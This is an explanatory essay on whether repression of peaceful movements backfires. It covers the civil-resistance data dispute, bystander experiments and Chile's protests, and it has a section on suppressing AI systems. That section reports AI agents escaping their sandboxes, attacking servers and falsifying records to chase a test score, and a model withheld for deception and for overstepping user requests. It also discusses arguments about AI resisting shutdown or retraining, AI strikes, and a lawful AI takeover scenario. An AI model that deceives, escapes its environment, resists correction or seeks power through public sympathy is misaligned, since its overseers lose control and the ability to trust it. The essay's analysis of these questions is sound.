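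A month without an announced protest could mean that people were content, so the researchers compared the index with known periods of martial law and emergency rule. The index tended to rise and fall with actual repression, even when a government had formally lifted the emergency but carried on as before. It also often indicated prevention in months when protests did break out, so it measures more than the absence of protest. It is still a rough measure for a single country in a single month.

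The findings fit the view that governments can avoid much of the backlash to repression by acting early. Reactive repression predicted the start of international sanctions, but preventive repression did not. Human Rights Watch reported on both, though its alerts tracked reactive repression more closely. Governments also seem to use more preventive repression when they have more money. When the world price of a country's export commodities rose, which brings money to the government in particular, preventive repression increased and reactive repression did not.

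Cuba used both approaches within a few months. In July 2021 security forces violently suppressed protests, and the United States responded with sanctions. In November security agents and government supporters confined dissidents to their homes to keep them from protesting, and no new sanctions followed.

When a government prevents a march, as in the second case, people have little to be outraged about. There are no deaths and no footage, and nobody can say how many people would have come. The government can give some other reason for arresting an organiser, and the would-be marchers may never find out how many others shared their views. Soldiers also never receive an order to fire on the crowd, which they might have disobeyed. This is a serious problem for the backfire view, which relies on people seeing an injustice and then withdrawing their cooperation. Prevention still carries some risk,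 because arresting a popular organiser or closing a main square can itself anger people. Sanctions don't measure that anger, only how foreign governments reacted.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Peaceful movements that collapse early are also likely to be missing from the data on campaigns. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) examines how much this could matter. An armed revolt produces casualties and attracts foreign attention even when it loses, whereas a peaceful campaign may be recorded only if it wins. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier identified 13 South American campaigns missing from Chenoweth and Stephan's data set. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including campaigns.

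Dworschak reran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolent campaigns was not statistically significant, although the book's table marked it as highly significant. A footnote explained that nonviolence and the number of participants were jointly significant. Dworschak then took the most comprehensive model that still showed a significant advantage, which covered 134 campaigns, and added simulated failures based on 28 real ones it had left out for lack of data. A single extra failed peaceful campaign usually made the advantage insignificant, even at the lenient 10 per cent significance level.

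This is less damaging than it sounds, because the original result had only just met the lenient standard and a small change could make it fall short. The model also held the number of participants constant, although attracting more participants is the main way peaceful methods are supposed to help. When Dworschak removed that control, the advantage grew and survived the addition of more failures, but factors the model omitted could still explain it. Dworschak concludes only that these data don't establish that peaceful campaigns are more effective, not that civil resistance fails or that violence works better.

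Converted into odds, the figures in Dworschak's replication imply that campaigns facing violent repression had about one-sixth the odds of success of other campaigns in one of the two fullest of these models, and about one-sixteenth in the other. This fits the view that repression usually works, but the models combine armed and peaceful campaigns, so they don't isolate the effect on peaceful ones. The separate 2008 analysis of peaceful campaigns found no significant effect of violent repression. Governments also don't use violence at random, so the campaigns they attacked may have had poor prospects anyway.

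Chenoweth and Stephan also concluded that nonviolent campaigns are as likely to succeed against repressive regimes as against milder ones, and this conclusion holds up better. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, describe it as a frontal challenge to conventional thinking. In the two fullest models, a government's democracy score had no detectable relation to whether a campaign succeeded. This is compatible with the harmful effect of violent repression, because dictatorships do not attack every campaign and democracies sometimes attack them too. A government's treatment of a campaign may therefore matter more to the outcome than its type of regime.

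### The dispute of 2026

In April 2026 Stephan and Chenoweth issued their corrected tables. In a paper dated 27 April, Crabtree and Holbein reported that the book had misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to favour civil resistance. They also found that the advantage of peaceful campaigns did not hold under modest and reasonable changes to the models, and they rejected the book's attempt to separate cause from correlation as relying on implausible assumptions. In their view, the evidence gives no clear basis for calling peaceful campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, but it does not show that nonviolence is counterproductive. Chenoweth and Stephan answered on 26 August with a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

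This dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones. It also casts doubt on the claim that peaceful campaigns withstand government violence much better than armed ones, since that claim rests on the same data and similar methods. The data never supported the stronger claim that attacking a peaceful campaign improves its chances, so the dispute doesn't affect it.

The claims about defection were already modest, and Dworschak points out that the book's tests of such mechanisms were often simple comparisons that could not rule out other explanations. Two findings hold up better because neither depends on peaceful campaigns winning more often than armed ones. Large-scale defection is linked to the success of peaceful campaigns, and Dahl and colleagues find that shirking is more common against peaceful campaigns and side-switching against armed ones. It remains unproven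 that repression causes disloyalty of any kind.

### Why peaceful movements now fail more often

Both sides of the dispute could accept that peaceful campaigns have been doing worse. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard University, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. That figure is not directly comparable with the 53 per cent success rate for 1900 to 2006, which covers a wider range of campaigns, but the direction is clear. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) found a decline since 2001. It also found that incidental violence by dissidents had become more common in mainly peaceful campaigns, which makes a crackdown easier for governments to justify.

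Movements with smaller aims have struggled too. Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang found that governments and other opponents have defeated campaigns over wages, the environment or civil rights more often in recent decades, and that partial concessions have become rarer.

Chenoweth does not think peaceful methods are the reason peaceful movements have become less effective, because armed revolutions are also less effective than at any other time in the past 125 years. Governments have learned, partly from one another, how movements win and have adapted. Their adaptations closely match the steps by which repression is supposed to backfire.

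The most direct ways governments keep repression from backfiring concern the security forces. In Serbia in 2000, police officers ordered to fire on demonstrators pretended not to hear. Governments now try to prevent such disobedience by teaching recruits that friendly protesters are agents of a foreign enemy. They pay off insiders, purge or jail people they suspect of disloyalty, and split up the security apparatus so that one unit's defection doesn't bring down the rest. Some use men in plain clothes to carry out the repression, whom witnesses cannot link to any particular force.

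Governments have also become better at controlling information. They buy or crush independent news outlets, spread disinformation and watch their opponents more closely. They avoid public brutality, target people they can easily portray as terrorists or traitors, and jail many people whom earlier governments might have killed. Finally, they divide the opposition. Infiltrators provoke movements into breaking discipline, while official propaganda sets one part of society against another. A movement that has lost its reputation for restraint, or that most people associate with a disliked minority, can expect less sympathy when the police attack it.

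Chenoweth's account fits the timing, but a talk describing these tactics around the world cannot show how much of the decline each one caused. Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, put part of the blame on the movements. Both work for organisations that promote nonviolent action and maintain that peaceful campaigns still outperform violent ones. They argue that as governments modernised repression, activists reduced nonviolent struggle to street protest and mistook visibility for leverage. A large march may attract cameras without doing the government the harm that even an unfilmed strike can do. Chenoweth makes a similar point about stay-at-home protests, which can stop an economy within days and give the police no crowd to attack.

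## The dispute over AI: would suppressing a peaceful system backfire?

A company that shut down an AI system over its open and peaceful objections would have advantages that the governments lacked in Dili and Sharpeville. It would own the system, keep most of the records of what happened, and need only a few employees to carry out the shutdown. But it would depend on customers who could leave and on engineers whom competitors would gladly hire.

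Nobody seems to have published a full comparison between civil resistance and the position of a peaceful AI system. Writers on conflict between humans and AI have instead drawn on theories of war and on contract and property law. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from their work and the research on backfire.

### The argument that it would

1. People outside the company see that the AI system presses its case openly and harms nobody.
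2. They learn that the company or a government has suppressed it.
3. Enough of them think the suppression unjust.
4. Those people have leverage over whoever ordered it, and they use it.

The premises about publicity and injustice come from Hess and Martin's conditions for backfire, and the one about leverage comes from Sharp's theory that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. If all four hold, suppressing the system harms the authority, but it backfires only if that harm exceeds what the authority gained. A company that only wanted to save money on servers might soon regret it, while one that believed the system was dangerous might accept heavy losses.

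Someone can find each of the four premises plausible and still expect backfire to be rare. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be about 6 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. Even a small chance of backfire could deter a company or ruler with much to lose.

Several groups could supply the leverage. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, and some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Business customers that have built products on a system have more to lose and more bargaining power. Laboratory staff can refuse to carry out a decision, resign or leak documents. A court could order a delay, but a human or a company would have to bring the case. Rival firms could hire staff who resign or advertise that they treat their own models better. Another state could penalise the company or offer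 to run the system itself, perhaps because it wants the technology.

So far there is little sign of anything like defection. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had told him that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine published their conversations but had no power over what Google did with LaMDA, and Google suspended him.

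### What theories of war and trade add

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines whether conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability would turn violent. Goldstein applies a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40 per cent of the original pot from fighting. Both would do better with any deal that gave each more than 40 per cent, so peace should be possible.

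Wars happen when the sides disagree about who would win or don't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between humans and AIs. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with them. And because AI systems keep improving, humans cannot count on a stronger system to respect terms that a weaker one accepted. An off-switch would also be hard to agree on, because accepting it would weaken the AI in every later negotiation.

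Goldstein discusses peaceful protest only briefly in his paper. He suggests that AI systems might first learn to act together by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool resources, make joint decisions and eventually fund their own police. A government that accepted this account might see even a harmless strike as the beginning of a rival state, and crush it early. Goldstein instead proposes giving AI systems economic rights and a place in democratic politics, because trading partners and democracies seldom fight each other.

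Goldstein deliberately treats humanity as one party and leaves out competition among interest groups within a state. Backfire depends on such divisions because it happens when customers, staff or courts turn against the people in charge. His model therefore can't show whether suppression would backfire. But neither side in the model can trust the other's promises, and backfire might help to solve that problem.

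That problem is central to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an article Goldstein wrote with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. The article starts from the fact that companies own the AI systems they make. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, so the owner has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it. A system that expects this has reason to resist, which gives humans reason to try harder. Each side then does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace.

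Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve the problem. They argue that humans could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grew more capable, because any security it gave the AI would reduce human control. *Beyond Control*, a forum post that supports their proposal, asks why humans would not discard such a promise once keeping it became burdensome.

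Backfire could make a company's promises to an AI more credible, because a promise is easier to believe when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. If companies regularly lost customers and staff after shutting down peaceful systems, an AI would have more reason to trust a company that promised not to do so. But such losses may not be regular, since even massacres of human protesters do not reliably backfire.

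Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides gain from each deal, and the prospect of many more deals makes peace worth more to them than a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein concede that no ordinary contract could stop the two sides from destroying each other, because nobody would be left to sue.

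Their proposal would also give some people a reason other than sympathy to oppose suppression. A drug company that relied on an AI research partner might fight its shutdown even if everyone at the company thought it had no feelings. The opposition would then come from self-interest instead of the sense of injustice in the reconstructed argument. But the company might be just as happy with a replacement, and under present law no court would enforce its contract with the AI.

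*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI should own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. It compares this to a person's right to bodily integrity, which nobody can sign away. If the law recognised such a right, retraining an AI without its consent might count as something like assault, and a court could forbid it. Like Salib and Goldstein, *Against Coercion* defends rights as a way to keep the peace. This strategic case for AI rights does not depend on public outrage on an AI's behalf, so it provides little evidence that the public would be outraged.

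### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can attack all four premises. An AI system may have trouble even convincing people that it is making a demand. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, raises this problem in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He objects that Anthropic trained its AI model, Claude, on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that when Claude later expresses the same uncertainty, this is a predictable product of the training and no evidence of an inner life. A company could likewise dismiss a plea against shutdown as a product of training.

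Peaceful conduct is also harder to verify in an AI system. Journalists at a march can see that people are unarmed, but they can't look inside an AI system, and the text it produces may be misleading. Suleyman describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were told to get the highest possible score on a test. They broke out of their isolated environments, attacked OpenAI's own servers and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified records of what they had done. The incident gives people reason to wonder what a polite and apparently cooperative system is doing elsewhere.

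The sceptics' best argument is that retraining leaves no body and need not produce any event that outsiders could notice. If a system told its operators on Monday that it did not want them to change its goals, they could retrain it by Friday to welcome the change. A journalist who interviewed it the following week would find it content, and the company could call the retraining an update. Survivors and relatives of those killed at Tahu Bein could still give the victims' names to a truth commission years later, but a retrained system might have nothing to report. The operators could keep a copy of the old version, but they would decide who saw it.

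A company can also stop a model before the public has used it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a gain OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

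These reports contain no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra objected, so the decision was not suppression as defined here. A model that had deceived people in tests would also be a poor example of a peaceful challenger. The case still shows how much a developer can do before outsiders have any experience of a system. No customers relied on this one, and nobody outside the company could compare it with the official description.

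It also shows the limits of secrecy, since a newspaper got the story before the company announced it. OpenAI chose to disclose other decisions itself. In its account of preparing the Astra models, OpenAI reports that after the Hugging Face incident it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Disclosure can also be slow. According to a news item that lamplighter (2026) reposted on the website Drudge Retort as *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, incidents involving OpenAI's models in June became public only in September.

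People who learned that a company had suppressed an AI might not think it unjust. Governments often falsely call peaceful protesters dangerous, but an AI company may have test results to support the same accusation, and a public already worried about AI may be grateful for its caution. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had called on OpenAI to reconsider its release of GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, as the same repost shows. But he also complained that without mandatory testing people had to trust companies to do the right thing, and that OpenAI had still not answered his questions. Reinterpretation would be the especially easy one of Martin's five methods for containing outrage, and sometimes the official explanation would be true.

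Goldstein gives another reason to doubt that people would object. He thinks humans are very likely to see AI systems as an out-group and that politicians may blame these systems for lost jobs. A government might then gain support by suppressing a harmless system. The company could also point out that it had stored the system and might restart it.

Finally, those who disapprove may lack leverage. Police officers often shirk their duties because they dread hurting people. An engineer who starts a retraining run sees no one injured and may regard the work as ordinary maintenance. Retraining takes only a handful of staff, and a manager can replace one who refuses more easily than a general can replace a regiment. Courts will usually let owners do as they like with their property. Customers may accept a newer model, and a rival company wanting to rescue the system would need its weights, which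 the original owner has no reason to hand over.

These objections are most convincing for retraining and for models that a company never releases. They are much weaker for withdrawing a popular system, which a company cannot hide from its users. A company that expected trouble could choose the quieter measure, as some governments prevent protests instead of attacking them. Backfire would then be most likely when a company misjudged its users or when something such as a court order or a sudden shortage of money forced it to act in public.

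Suppression could also affect how later AI systems behave, since they could learn from their training data how people had treated earlier ones, even in cases few humans had cared about. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that advanced systems may be less willing to cooperate with humans who treat them as objects to delete at will. They compare this with police work, where a cooperative suspect is easier to bring in. If they are right, suppression could backfire even if no human objected. Developers might train later systems to cooperate regardless, but nobody knows how well that would work on a system able to recognize the attempt.

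### When backfire protects a dangerous system

A third position accepts that suppressing an AI could backfire and regards this as a danger, because the outrage that protects a harmless system from a careless company could also protect a harmful one from people trying to correct it. Suppose that OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra before discovering its faults, that millions of people had grown fond of it, and that it had politely asked to stay in service. It would have been just as prone to deceive, but its admirers might have made OpenAI hesitate to withdraw it. Public support could therefore keep the most persuasive systems in service even if they were not the safest.

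Alexander and Simon name four prominent people who fear that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off: Suleyman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark. In his essay, Suleyman argues that AIs are not conscious and that a "growing chorus" of people, in which he includes the AI Rights Institute, is encouraging the public to believe they are. He thinks that granting AIs rights would make them much harder to control, and that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control.

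Suleyman is at least as worried about how such ideas would affect the models. In an interview reported by TechSpot in December 2026, he called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not adopt them while he was there. He argued that a model will become extremely difficult to control if developers tell it during training that they will consider its feelings and needs. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) notes that he objects to this choice of training, and that his objection does not depend on any finding that Claude has experiences.

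His main example is the Hugging Face incident. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had also believed that humans were imprisoning them unfairly. Such a belief might have made it worse, but by his own account the agents were pursuing a test score. The incident shows that AI systems can coordinate and deceive without any sense of grievance, but not how much a grievance would add.

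Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake, but considers the possibility serious enough to justify caution. In October 2026 it prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The rule applies only in extreme cases, so it does not cover a user who swears at Claude in frustration.

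In practice, these measures have reduced Anthropic's control only slightly. The abuse rule restricts users and does not prevent the company from shutting Claude down or retraining it. Anthropic still retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, though it interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog after it expressed a wish to keep publishing its reflections. Suleyman objects less to the present concessions than to the expectations they may create in Claude and in the public.

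The two sides also disagree about open refusal. Suleyman criticises Anthropic for telling Claude that it may act as a conscientious objector, openly refusing to take part in what it thinks is wrong. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a model that learns it may need to push back will do so. One could reply that a system with an accepted way to object has less reason to resist in secret. Both effects could occur, so developers would see more objections but might face less sabotage. Neither Suleyman's essay nor the interview offers an experiment to show which effect is larger.

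Alexander and Simon think the conflict between AI rights and human control is smaller than it looks. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights and current state. Human rights law already allows states to restrict people's liberty for public safety, for instance through quarantine or pretrial detention. Alexander and Simon argue that US law could similarly allow a mandatory off-switch for AI systems, even ones it recognised as persons, provided that someone regularly reviewed whether each system was safe. They do not want such rights for today's systems, and they say a ban on building more person-like ones may be the better plan.

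Regular reviews would make suppression harder to hide, but they would also give the public less reason to think it unjust. Ideally, people would accept a suspension that followed the rules and get angry only if a company ignored the rules. But reviews could also calm the public without correcting an abuse, as Martin thinks official inquiries can. Retraining is harder to fit into this scheme because it changes the weights that a suspension is supposed to preserve.

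### Taking power without violence

Some researchers worry that AI systems could gain control by entirely lawful means, helped at every step by public sympathy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imaginary future in which many people come to see humanoid robots as friends. Some owners train or ask their robots to argue that they are sentient. Critics compare the robots' treatment to slavery, and more and more countries give certain robots the same legal rights as humans.

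Robots then join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity, and AI systems win elections because they are better at politics. Within a few years they do most of the work and outnumber human voters. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and most of the remaining humans starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

The humans in this story protest peacefully, but the robots don't need their labour or their votes, so the humans lack the leverage that the last premise of the argument for backfire requires. Some humans turn to violence, and the robots kill them. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as an avoidable possibility, and it depends on governments granting robots one right after another without keeping any lasting protection for humans. Still, it shows why someone might oppose the first concession even if the system that asked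 for it was harmless.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. He says AI systems might also gain power indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want. A system that benefited from public sympathy would have an incentive to encourage it, whether or not the system had any experiences. Bales thinks the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative.

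Whether a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems would be wrong depends partly on what the systems were like. If they could suffer and enjoy life as humans do, it would be hard to object to their lawful success simply because they were made of silicon. But humans would still be responsible for which systems they built. Even a lawful majority can vote to take what a minority needs to live. Elections would also be a problem if AI systems could vote, since a company could make a million copies of a system before polling day.

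## How bystanders react when they see repression

If repression regularly backfires, many bystanders should turn against the authority, but if it usually works, most should stay at home out of fear, indifference or relief that someone has restored order. Researchers have tested these predictions with surveys, experiments and daily records of protest. Some studies measure disapproval, others measure willingness to protest, and a few measure what people did.

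### What 91 articles report

In a draft dated March 2025, Ritter and colleagues reviewed 91 articles on the effects of repression. They took the relevant articles published in three leading political science journals between 2004 and 2023 and added often-cited ones from more specialised journals. Fifty-eight of the articles were about how repression affected dissent, for example whether protests became larger, more frequent or more violent. Of these, 35 (60.3 per cent) reported that repression increased dissent, 15 (25.9 per cent) identified conditions in which it deterred people, and eight had mixed results. The other 33 articles were about public attitudes. Repression lowered support for the government in 19 of them (57.6 per cent), and support held steady or rose in 14 (42.4 per cent).

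These percentages are shares of articles, not of crackdowns, so they don't show that a crackdown has about a 60 per cent chance of backfiring. An article about one march counts as much as an article about a thousand marches, and several articles may cover the same uprising. The search also favoured work that used the words "backlash" or "backfire", although Ritter and colleagues included other studies of how repression affected later dissent.

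Researchers' interests can distort the count further. Suppose 20 of 100 crackdowns backfire. If researchers write about 15 of those 20 but only ten of the other 80, then 60 per cent of the crackdowns they cover will have backfired, three times the true rate. Deterrence could distort the count in the opposite direction.

More dissent doesn't always leave the authority worse off. A government might accept a month of bigger marches in order to jail the people who could have organised a general strike. The review shows that many researchers have found both reactions, but it gives no rate for either.

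### Anger, organisation and learning

Ritter and colleagues found three main explanations for why repression would lead people to protest. One is that people who think an attack is unjust become outraged and support the victims, which may happen more readily if their own families suffered state violence in the past.

Repression can also make organising easier. Dissidents who meet in prison may form networks that outlast their sentences, and exiles may find it easier to raise money and reach an audience abroad than at home. But repression can just as well make organising harder, and assassinating a leader may end a movement.

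The third explanation is that people learn something from seeing repression. They may discover that the government breaks its own laws, or that many of their neighbours are as unhappy as they are. But they may also learn that the government is stronger or more determined than they thought, and decide to keep out of its way. Governments try to influence what people learn by portraying protesters as dangerous, which presumably works best on people who already dislike the protesters.

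Learning is the most common explanation, with 37 articles, followed by anger with 35 and organising with 25. Some articles offer more than one. Almost none test their explanations. A typical study might show that a government's approval rating fell after a crackdown and attribute this to anger without measuring what people felt. Others say that bystanders learned something without showing what they learned.

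To work out what each explanation requires, Ritter and colleagues built a mathematical model of a bystander who is deciding whether to join a protest. She joins if her expected gain from taking part exceeds her cost. An earlier act of repression can change that expected gain in four ways, because the model separates the activists' response from the government's:

*Change in willingness to join = anger + effect of what activists do next + effect of what the government is expected to do next + effect of new beliefs*

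Any of the four terms can be negative. Suppose joining has drawbacks that a bystander rates at 10 units and benefits she rates at 8, so she stays at home. The police then shoot some protesters. Her anger adds 5 to the benefits, but the arrest of the organisers subtracts 2 and her expectation of more shooting subtracts 4. The total falls to 7, so she is even less likely to join, although she is furious. If the organisers had escaped and redoubled their efforts, adding 2 instead of subtracting 2, the total would have been 11 and she would have joined.

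She is equally angry in both versions. A researcher who only counted marchers would see repression deter people in one version and provoke them in the other, but could not tell why. This may help explain why Sutton, Butcher and Svensson found that killings were more likely to increase protest where a campaign was already organised.

In the model, anger alone is also not enough to make a bystander protest. She has to feel that protesting is a worthwhile way to act on her anger. If she would be just as upset after the march as before, her anger gives her no reason to go.

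### Experiments with imaginary protests

Governments do not repress at random, but survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose the details of the event they describe to each respondent.

In *Street-level Repression*, Curtice and Behlendorf (2021) used this method in Uganda, where an elected but authoritarian government relies on the police to control its opponents. In June and July 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,920 people. Each respondent imagined either watching a rally or taking part in one. The police used force to keep order in half of the versions and excessive force in the other half.

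People who heard about excessive force expressed less support for the police. This loss of support was general and did not depend on whether respondents had imagined themselves as participants or onlookers. In some parts of the population, people who heard about excessive force were also more willing to criticise the police publicly and to protest. The experiment therefore supports the claim that police brutality turns bystanders against the police, but suggests that more people disapprove than are prepared to act.

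Curtice and Behlendorf found that brutality reduces support for the police compared with restraint. They did not compare excessive force with no force at all, because they wanted to separate the police's work of protecting people from their work of suppressing the opposition. A government that breaks up rallies with what the public regards as reasonable force might lose much less support. The respondents also read a plain description of what the police had done. After a real crackdown, they would probably have heard the government's version too.

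Other experiments vary what the protesters do. On the backfire view, people judge repression partly by how its targets behave. Dahlum, Pinckney and Wig (2023), in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in the autumn of 2019. Respondents supported nonviolent movements much more than violent ones. They seemed to prefer nonviolence mainly because they thought it was morally right, and less because they expected it to work.

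Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they averaged the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis, *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*. Participants had read news articles about real or invented protests and then said how they felt about the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest increased support by a modest 0.25 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 60th percentile.

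Violent protest had no clear effect on sympathy, which fell by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. On these figures, peaceful movements had the advantage because they gained sympathy, not because violent movements lost much of it. This counts slightly against the idea that bystanders recoil from any group that turns violent.

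The 33-country survey and the meta-analysis show that people prefer peaceful challengers, which is one of the theory's requirements, but neither measures backfire directly. People can prefer the protesters without becoming angry at the police. Reading one article is also very different from living through months of unrest. *Do Protests Work?*, a review that discusses the meta-analysis, puts the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90 per cent but says it is unclear how well the results generalise.

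A movement's past can change how people judge its present methods. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, reports four experiments, each with 447 to 466 participants, on when outsiders would back a movement that permitted violence. Three used invented movements in Bhutan or the United Kingdom, and the fourth used a real American one. In the three with invented movements, participants were more willing to support violence if they read that the movement had turned to it after peaceful methods failed. A government that blocks every peaceful route may therefore gain less from provoking its opponents into violence.

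### When repression looks like ordinary administration

Bystanders react differently when authorities deny protesters a permit instead of using force. Russian officials often refuse to authorise demonstrations, which makes taking part illegal. In *This Rally Is Not Authorized*, Tertytchnaya (2023) combined detailed records of authorised and unauthorised protests in Russia with a survey experiment. Refusing permission made it harder for protesters to win public support and changed how much their nonviolent conduct helped them.

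If a government tells people that a gathering is illegal, they may see troublemakers even in a crowd standing quietly in a square. The government has then weakened sympathy for the protesters before the police arrive. This is a problem for the simplest version of the backfire theory, which assumes that bystanders will recognise and reward peaceful behaviour.

Criminal charges can have a similar effect. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and prominent critic of Xi Jinping, to 18 years in prison for corruption. In a survey experiment reported in *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu found that charging dissidents with non-political crimes made people less willing to act on the dissidents' behalf and more supportive of punishing them. The authority does not need to hide the arrest, because the public takes it for ordinary law enforcement.

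Both findings fit Martin's account of how authorities contain outrage by devaluing their targets and reinterpreting events. They are stronger evidence than his case studies because the description was assigned at random, so differences in the dissidents' popularity cannot explain the result. Governments also have a reason to prefer this kind of repression, since it can increase support for the authority as well as avoid a backlash.

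Access to information also matters after open violence. Using a survey that questioned the same people in Moldova more than once, Pop-Eleches and Way found that whether repression caused a backlash depended on censorship.

### A shooting and its aftermath

Studies of real events lack the control of an experiment, but they can record what people do. *Police Repression and Protest Behavior* uses an accident in Chile, where a policeman's stray bullet killed a student during a large protest. Because the student was hit by chance, his school and neighbourhood were not singled out for being especially rebellious.

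Researchers tracked the daily attendance of the schoolmates of a student who was killed, and of students who lived near where he died, over hundreds of school days with and without protests. Students who skip class on the day of a march may well be marching, although some just stay home. After the killing, his schoolmates were absent less often on protest days, which suggests that fear kept them away from the marches. The effect wore off, and it did not appear among students who only lived nearby, so knowing the victim evidently mattered more than being close to the scene.

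But the killing also led more students to join a student-led boycott two years later. The violence would therefore have seemed to work in the first weeks, but to have backfired by the time of the boycott. The students' fear may have faded while their grievance remained, or those who were still afraid may have joined the boycott because it felt safer than a march. In either case, the people who reacted had a personal connection to the victim, whereas the theory of backfire usually relies on distant bystanders.

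### Chile in 2019

A much larger wave of protest began in Chile in October 2019, after the government raised public transport fares in the capital by 30 pesos. Police estimated that almost five million people took part before the end of the year. The protests were not entirely peaceful. Some people built barricades and set fire to underground stations, and the president declared a state of emergency. Police injured thousands of people, and hundreds of protesters lost sight in one or both eyes to rubber bullets.

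In *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, Castro (2024) examined how different police tactics affected later protests in 346 municipalities over 74 days. She matched 3,318 protest events reported in the press with 2,305 acts of repression recorded in legal complaints. In her summary, arrests and beatings were associated with more protest, and rubber bullets with less.

In a simple model, beatings were strongly linked to protests the next day. When Castro controlled for factors such as the weather, the day of the week and the number of police, the link became too weak to distinguish from chance. The table shows the results of her fuller models, converted to the percentage change in the number of protests for each additional reported act.

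| Police tactic | Used the day before | Used in the previous three days | Used in the previous seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | No clear link | 8% more protests | No clear link |
| Beatings | No clear link | No clear link | 8% fewer protests |
| Rubber bullets | No clear link | 4% fewer protests | 2% fewer protests |
| Tear gas or water cannon | No clear link | No clear link | 25% more protests |

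The evidence that rubber bullets deterred protest is fairly consistent, since it appears over both of the longer periods. The evidence that beatings provoked protest is weak, and over a week they seem to have discouraged it. Arrests, tear gas and water cannon look more likely to have provoked protest, though the effect appears for each over only one of the three periods.

Castro explains the pattern partly by the risk of injury to protesters. Tear gas is unpleasant but rarely maims anyone, so people who are angry about it can come back without much fear of lasting harm, whereas a rubber bullet can blind them. A 2021 online survey that she reports makes this explanation more plausible. Well over half of respondents thought the police were at least sometimes justified in using tear gas, while about two thirds thought they were rarely or never justified in using rubber bullets. Yet rubber bullets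 were associated with fewer protests than tear gas. Repression can evidently deter protest even when the public disapproves of it, much as it deters the furious bystander in Ritter and colleagues' model.

None of this proves that the tactics caused the changes. Police tend to use tear gas where crowds are large and likely to return, so its use could be linked to later protests even if the gas had no effect. The records also include only acts that someone complained about, with just 258 arrests in the whole country, so they are better suited to studying arrests that people considered abusive than arrests in general. Castro counted protests without measuring their size, so her data would show an increase if three gatherings of 500 people replaced one march of 10,000.

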